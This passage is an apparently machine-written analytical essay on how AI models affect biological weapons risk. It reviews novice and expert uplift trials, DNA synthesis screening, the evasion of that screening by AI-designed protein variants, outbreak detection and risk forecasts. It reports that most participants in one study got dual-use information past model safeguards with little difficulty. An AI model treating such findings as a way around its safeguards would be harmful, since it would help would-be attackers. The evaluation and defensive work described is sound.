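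If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, doubling the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people who recognised a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. The estimate also covers only one of the three tasks. The reanalysis is a good reason to expect more people to succeed if the trial were repeated with current models, but only a repeat can show whether novices would follow better advice successfully.

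### Novices at a computer

AI has made a much bigger difference on tasks that need no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and computing tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

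Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A beginner can lose much of a model's benefit by overruling a correct answer or asking a poor question.

The study's result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the result depends heavily on how typical they were. Some participants had tested language models before, which most novices have not. On the other hand, everyone who attempted the hardest virology problem received the published paper behind it, which probably made AI look less useful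 than it would have been to someone without the paper.

Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work. This reflects poorly on the safeguards of mid-2025, but the evidence is limited. Most participants used models released before the stronger protections of 2025, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had them. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique published on a personal blog, adds that all but one of the task sets were too harmless to reveal much about weapons. Safeguards should let people answer harmless questions. The 2026 refusal tests are a better guide to what models now block.

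AI may have improved people's answers more than their laboratory work because Zhang and colleagues scored answers one at a time, whereas a single bad answer in the laboratory can spoil everything that follows. If a job needs ten correct answers in a row, a model that is right 90% of the time will get all ten right about 35% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time will do so about 90% of the time. Modest gains in accuracy could therefore suddenly improve what novices can complete, provided that they can do the physical work. The reanalysis of the Boston trial complicates the simpler explanation that AI helps only with thinking, since the models there failed at a step that involved no physical work.

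### Findings from two government laboratories

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied both planning and laboratory work. It asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

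Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made a feasible plan "almost five times more likely". Odds compare successes with failures, so the effect of multiplying them by 4.7 depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 1% did, AI would raise the figure to about 4.5%, nearly five times as many. If 10% did, it would rise to 34%, and if half did, to 82%, less than twice as many. The institute did not publish the underlying rates.

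The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with the Boston result, where heavier use of AI did not predict success. But the institute gave no sample sizes for the laboratory studies and no success rate for people working without AI, so its finding doesn't show how much the model contributed. The link between use and success may arise because keen, persistent people both consult a model more often and do better work.

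A much smaller American study does have a comparison group. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of practical biology. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at their first attempt at a harmless three-day task, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

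The study is more useful for its staff's observations. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A text-based model seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials of this kind will rarely be big enough to give a firm statistical result, so they should record in detail how AI helps or misleads people. The reanalysis of the Boston trial supports this view, because it found something in the notebooks and transcripts that the success rates had not shown.

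### Trials with experts

AI could help experts more than novices, because experts can ask better questions and spot more of its mistakes, although novices may have more to learn from it. OpenAI compared the two groups in a 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests. Compared with those who did not have the model, experts who had it scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale for the accuracy of their written answers, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results are a reason not to assume that novices benefit most.

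Later trials found larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. They scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. Nobody carried out the plans.

Anthropic published two more trials in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, participants planned work with viruses. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports that their plans averaged 4.3 critical errors with the new model and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete plan. The second trial covered scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

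The drop from an average of 6.6 critical errors per plan to 4.3 is an improvement, but the numbers are noisy. Plans made with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those made with its successor. And when one critical error is enough to make a plan fail, the drop may not change the outcome at all. Further progress is more worrying, because removing the last few errors matters far more than removing the first few.

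By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It had also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same conclusions about that model, which still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

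The first of these conclusions goes beyond what the Boston trial showed, though it concerns models more than a year newer than those in the trial. No published laboratory trial has tested it. It is still a reasonable basis for keeping strict filters, because a developer that waits for proof of danger may get it too late.

### The sceptics' case, and what has changed

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in late 2024, Aidan Peppin, Anka Reuel, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether language models would give people the information and plans for an attack, and whether specialised biology tools would help someone make something new. They found the research on both questions immature, often speculative and not transparent enough about its methods. They concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate biological risk, and called for more rigorous tests of what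 future systems might add.

This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024. The best-known experiments were OpenAI's with GPT-4 and one by the RAND Corporation in which teams planned imaginary attacks. Both had found no significant advantage over the internet. Many of the more alarming studies had shown only that a chatbot would provide certain information, and did not test whether a person could find it as easily elsewhere.

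Part of the sceptics' case is now out of date. Two studies with comparison groups have found that AI greatly improves what novices can do on paper or at a computer, and even the lower bounds of their intervals, 2.63 and 2.8, are well above 1. Models have also overtaken specialists on many tests of knowledge. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on practical questions in their own specialities. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the Boston trial.

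The rest of Peppin and colleagues' case has held up fairly well. They doubted that information alone would make people dangerous, and the only large laboratory trial found that AI help had no significant effect on finishing the work. Their criticism of weak methods still applies to some of the most cited results, including laboratory findings published without sample sizes. But the reanalysis suggests the Boston result may not last, because the models' bad advice may have been part of what stopped people, and that advice is already improving.

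### The trials nobody has published

The most useful evidence now would come from two kinds of trial that nobody has published. One would have experienced biologists do laboratory work with and without AI, since the expert trials so far stop at written plans. The other would be a large laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. The largest laboratory trial so far used models that are now well over a year old.

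Good advice might help an experienced biologist more than a novice, because the biologist already has many of the manual skills that novices lack, or it might help less, because an expert needs less of it. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This evidence is indirect because it concerns scientists' ordinary work, and it cannot replace a trial in which some scientists have to do without AI.

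Most tests of the newest models don't involve human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes biology tests in which the model alone predicts the results of experiments, devises computational methods and runs a simulated laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the same model highly capable on biology benchmarks, but not clearly better than earlier models. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat, but high scores on similar tests had led people to expect more from AI help than the Boston trial found.

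Better trials face bigger obstacles than money. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of one widely used set of biology questions at $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR therefore proposes a large trial of several models about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Trials with experts would be harder because skilled biologists are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to invent something, and the work could produce dangerous knowledge.

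Active Site wants to repeat its trial as models improve and to extend it to other groups, such as doctoral students. The forecasters who overestimated AI in 2025 expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% by 2030. A much higher completion rate would be a strong reason to tighten the filters on closed models already in use. METR points out that its plan assumes a release can be reversed in this way. An open-weight release can't be, so the trial would have to come first.

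## Defences that do not depend on secrecy

Once a dangerous capability is available in an open-weight model, people depend on defences that work even if an attacker has the instructions. The attacker still needs materials, and an outbreak still has to spread from person to person. DNA suppliers can check what they sell and to whom. Governments can watch for outbreaks, prepare vaccines and treatments, and make shared air safer. AI can speed up parts of all this work, mostly those done on a computer.

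### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes it. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Screening means checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical. Screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, so a model without safeguards does not weaken it.

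The American approach to screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids dates from 2010. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the discussions, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. The resulting voluntary guidance asked companies to check both the sequence and the customer. He thinks the experts did much less about intent because they knew less about it. More recent guidance, described on the US health department's ASPR page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also covers makers of benchtop machines and asks everyone who transfers a risky sequence to keep a record.

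DNA suppliers and AI developers both have difficulty judging a customer's intent, but a DNA supplier can do it more easily. The supplier has the customer's name and delivery address. It also does not have to answer within seconds, so an employee can contact the laboratory and ask what the order is for.

### How AI exposed a gap in screening

Screening programs mostly look for similarities to known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can design proteins that do not exist in nature. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether the programs could detect such designs. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the Microsoft-led project used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and the programs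 missed thousands of them.

Before publishing, the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the screening software, as co-author Eric Horvitz explains in *The Paraphrase Project*. The repaired programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that looked most likely to work. This is coordinated disclosure applied to biology, and it was possible because the flaw was in software that somebody could update.

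The team never made the proteins, so it had to predict which variants would work, and the 97% figure covers only those it thought more likely to. All the variants also came from known hazards. A comment collected by the Science Media Centre describes predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous as a significant future challenge. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, and his colleagues have asked whether it is easier to get AI to design a new harmful function or to detect one that nobody has seen before. He told The Washington Times (2025) that he still wasn't sure.

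Missing one order matters less if the attacker's other orders raise an alarm. If an attacker places two orders and each independently has a 3% chance of escaping notice, the chance that both escape is about one in 1,100. A supplier that stops an order can also give the authorities a name and an address, whereas a chatbot's refusal usually reveals little about who asked the question.

The paper in *Science* reported general results and left out the details that could help an attacker. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers who want them must give their identity, employer and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The material can be released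 later if the danger passes. In 2011 the US advisory board wanted something similar for the bird flu papers, but no organisation existed to run it.

### The American rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening, which will come fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out who must do what:

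| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Laboratories with federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers |
| Certified suppliers | Screen orders with a government-verified program, check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Refuse any job that a verified program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
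| The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and red-team suppliers and their software |

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Under the previous (2024) framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting by *Science*, says Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

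The biggest gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to check everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 also reports criticism from two biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were too loose, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that newly made DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Endy worried that NIST might not get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

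Congress could close the funding gap. Bills in both chambers have bipartisan support, and NTI wants the new Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. Large American suppliers already support legislation for the whole market, partly because responsible firms now compete with firms that skip the checks. In June, the heads of major AI developers, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter. HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter as a rare point of consensus.

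An American screening law would leave foreign suppliers free to sell unscreened DNA outside the United States. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the law could still spread screening abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

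*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Buying DNA should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Meeting the first target could still leave almost one supplier in five without full screening, so Sentinel Bio also wants enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers are lax. Screening therefore depends on some secrecy about suppliers' weaknesses, though not about biology.

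### Detecting outbreaks early

If an attacker gets past every earlier check, how many people fall ill depends heavily on how soon somebody notices. An outbreak grows roughly exponentially at first. If infections double every d days, a warning that arrives t days sooner finds fewer infections by a factor of

2^(t/d)

With infections doubling every three days, a warning two weeks sooner means about 25 times fewer infections to deal with.

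The Belfer Center says public health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. AI can help by searching genetic sequences from sewage or hospital samples for anything unfamiliar, and by combining weak signals from many places. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes AI one of its technology priorities and calls for investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance, diagnostics and methods of tracing an outbreak to its source.

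The slower work happens outside the computer. Somebody has to collect and process the samples every week, even in years when nothing happens, and a government has to keep paying for it. Officials must then decide whether an alarm is real, since closing an airport over a false one would be expensive. If they take two weeks to decide, they lose the 25-fold advantage in the example.

Much of the present warning system depends on doctors reporting unusual illnesses, which they cannot do until patients have symptoms. RAND calls the hardest case for detection a "silent" scenario, in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. Only regular testing of apparently healthy people, or of their sewage, would be likely to find it in time.

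### Vaccines and treatments

Design accounted for little of the delay in making COVID-19 vaccines available. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI system that designed it instantly would have saved two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months later.

Testing, including a trial with 30,000 volunteers, took most of the remaining time. With better computing, the researchers could have found volunteers faster or analysed the results sooner, but they would still have had to wait for some people to catch the disease and for any side effects to appear. Manufacture and distribution took even longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

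AI might save more time on diseases where scientists do not know what a vaccine should target, and on treatments, where they may have to search a huge number of possible molecules. It could also help before an outbreak, for instance by suggesting one vaccine for a whole family of viruses. Researchers could then complete early trials in advance, and governments could pay to keep factories ready.

Even so, a vaccine could arrive too late in what RAND calls the "fast" scenario, a lethal disease that spreads rapidly between people. If infections doubled every three days, a thousand would become a million in a month. Other measures have to slow the disease while vaccine trials go on.

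### Respirators and clean air

Respirators and air filters can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. They remove particles from the air whatever the virus's genes, so a newly designed virus gives an attacker less advantage over a filter than over a vaccine. A separate RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), covers such measures.

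A simplified calculation shows what clean air might achieve. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air of a well-mixed room settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate of removal. Suppose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more changes an hour. Removal triples, so the amount of virus falls to a third. Suppose also that each infected person would otherwise infect three others, all through the shared air of such rooms. If infections fell in proportion to the virus, each person would infect only one other, and the outbreak would stop growing. A real outbreak would be harder to stop, because people also infect each other at close range and many buildings would have no filter.

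AI adds least to defences such as air filters and respirators. It can help engineers to model the airflow in a building or planners to decide which buildings to equip first, but companies still have to make and fit the filters, and people have to agree to wear respirators. Fitting filters in a country's schools would take years, while an attacker's AI can improve over a weekend. But governments can do this work before any attack, and stockpiled respirators do not need a new clinical trial when the pathogen changes. Governments could start by equipping the staff of hospitals, power stations and waterworks.

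These measures have limits too. In RAND's third, "saturating" scenario, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, so people might need protection indefinitely. That would be far harder than wearing a respirator until a vaccine arrives.

### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 the RAND Corporation published a plan that combines these defences with controls on AI. According to Axios, its nine measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying.

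The first aim covers safeguards on leading AI models and on the biological tools and datasets that researchers now share freely. Detection could improve if organisations pooled what they know. An AI company might see a worrying conversation, a DNA supplier an odd order and a government agency a suspicious payment, and each might dismiss its own evidence as unimportant. RAND counts preparing the public health system as deterrence because attackers achieve less if a country can contain the attack.

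ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND's analysts divided possible attackers into six types and found that the measures work differently on them. A lone person with little training may be impossible to deter but can fail for lack of information or materials. A state has its own scientists and suppliers, so outsiders can seldom block it, but its government has territory, trade and a population to lose. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

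The filters and order screening discussed so far therefore mainly protect against individuals and small groups. For states, the ability to trace an attack matters more, because a government that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. A strong public health system may also deter states, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strategy for the United States based on this idea. Such a system would probably not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, but it would still reduce the number of deaths.

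The plan considers only events about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. A measure that does little against such an event could still be valuable against a smaller one. Several of the nine measures would be weaker if the United States adopted them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

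### Does biology favour attack?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a RAND team's judgement that biology currently favours the attacker. The team compared the two sides' advantages, according to a summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Defenders have to stop every dangerous pathogen, because a single one that gets through could cause a global catastrophe. The only advantage the team found for defenders was that governments, universities and companies have more money and better facilities and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. It thought this advantage might shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI supplies more of the expertise.

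Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI improves attack significantly faster than defence, because AI advice and design tools can improve as fast as computing does and the physical infrastructure for defence cannot. The vaccine and air filter examples support the claim about defence. The claim about attack is less certain, since an attacker also has to do slow physical work, and the Boston trial found no significant overall benefit from AI in the laboratory.

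In a workshop report, CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is more hopeful. It concludes that the technologies for a strong defence are "now largely available" but that nobody has joined them into a working system. Because attackers would probably act covertly, CGSR treats detecting an attack and identifying who was responsible as central. It expects AI to help with both and with producing treatments quickly. Endy, also optimistic, told The Washington Times that "biosecurity victory is possible".

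RAND's team judged the balance as it is, while the Livermore workshop described the system defenders could build with existing technology, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The main disagreement is over whether governments will pay for that system before attackers become more capable. In the formal models, growth on both sides eventually favours a defender who can cover nearly every weakness. In biology, clean air and respirators come closest to such coverage because they protect against many airborne pathogens at once, but they protect only the people who have them.

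Whether conditions "favour attack" can also depend on the stage of the attack. An attacker may have the advantage once a contagious pathogen is spreading, yet still be unlikely to get that far. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons are evidence that the earlier stages are difficult, and AI could make them easier without changing what happens after a release.

### What experts expect mitigations to achieve

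*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, is the largest survey so far of how AI might affect this risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause, deliberately or not, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

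*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that experts' risk estimates fell back close to the original level when they were asked to imagine mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. The experts evidently thought these measures could remove most of the risk that AI would add. But the new American screening policy does not bind private buyers, and open-weight models come with few effective safeguards, so we cannot assume the world already has this protection.

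The forecasters expected AI to reach the hypothetical abilities no earlier than 2030, but the institute's work with SecureBio indicated that some models already had some of them. In the later survey about the Boston trial, most respondents expected AI to help novices much more than it did. These errors suggest that experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much a good test score helps in a laboratory. The 1.5% estimate depends partly on test scores, so it may be too high for the abilities it describes.

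A decade without such an epidemic would do little to settle which estimate is right, since it would be likely at both 0.3% and 1.5% a year. The estimates are also medians, which do not show how much the experts disagreed. They can support a case for precautions whose burdens are small compared with 100,000 deaths, but they are too uncertain to show that one more safeguard would reduce the risk by a specific fraction of a percentage point.

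Another method is to break the risk into parts. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six quantities, beginning with how many people have the intent and resources to attack and ending with how many might die. It draws on past cases and interviews as well as forecasting data, so it is not a fully independent check on surveys. In a simplified form, the calculation is

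expected deaths = attempts × chance of making the weapon × chance of releasing it × chance of an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

Halving any one of these quantities halves expected deaths. A disease-monitoring system that halved the deaths in an epidemic would reduce expected deaths as much as a filter that halved the chance of making the weapon, and it would keep working after an unguarded model became available. If a filter, order screening and public health measures each halved a different quantity, expected deaths would fall to an eighth.
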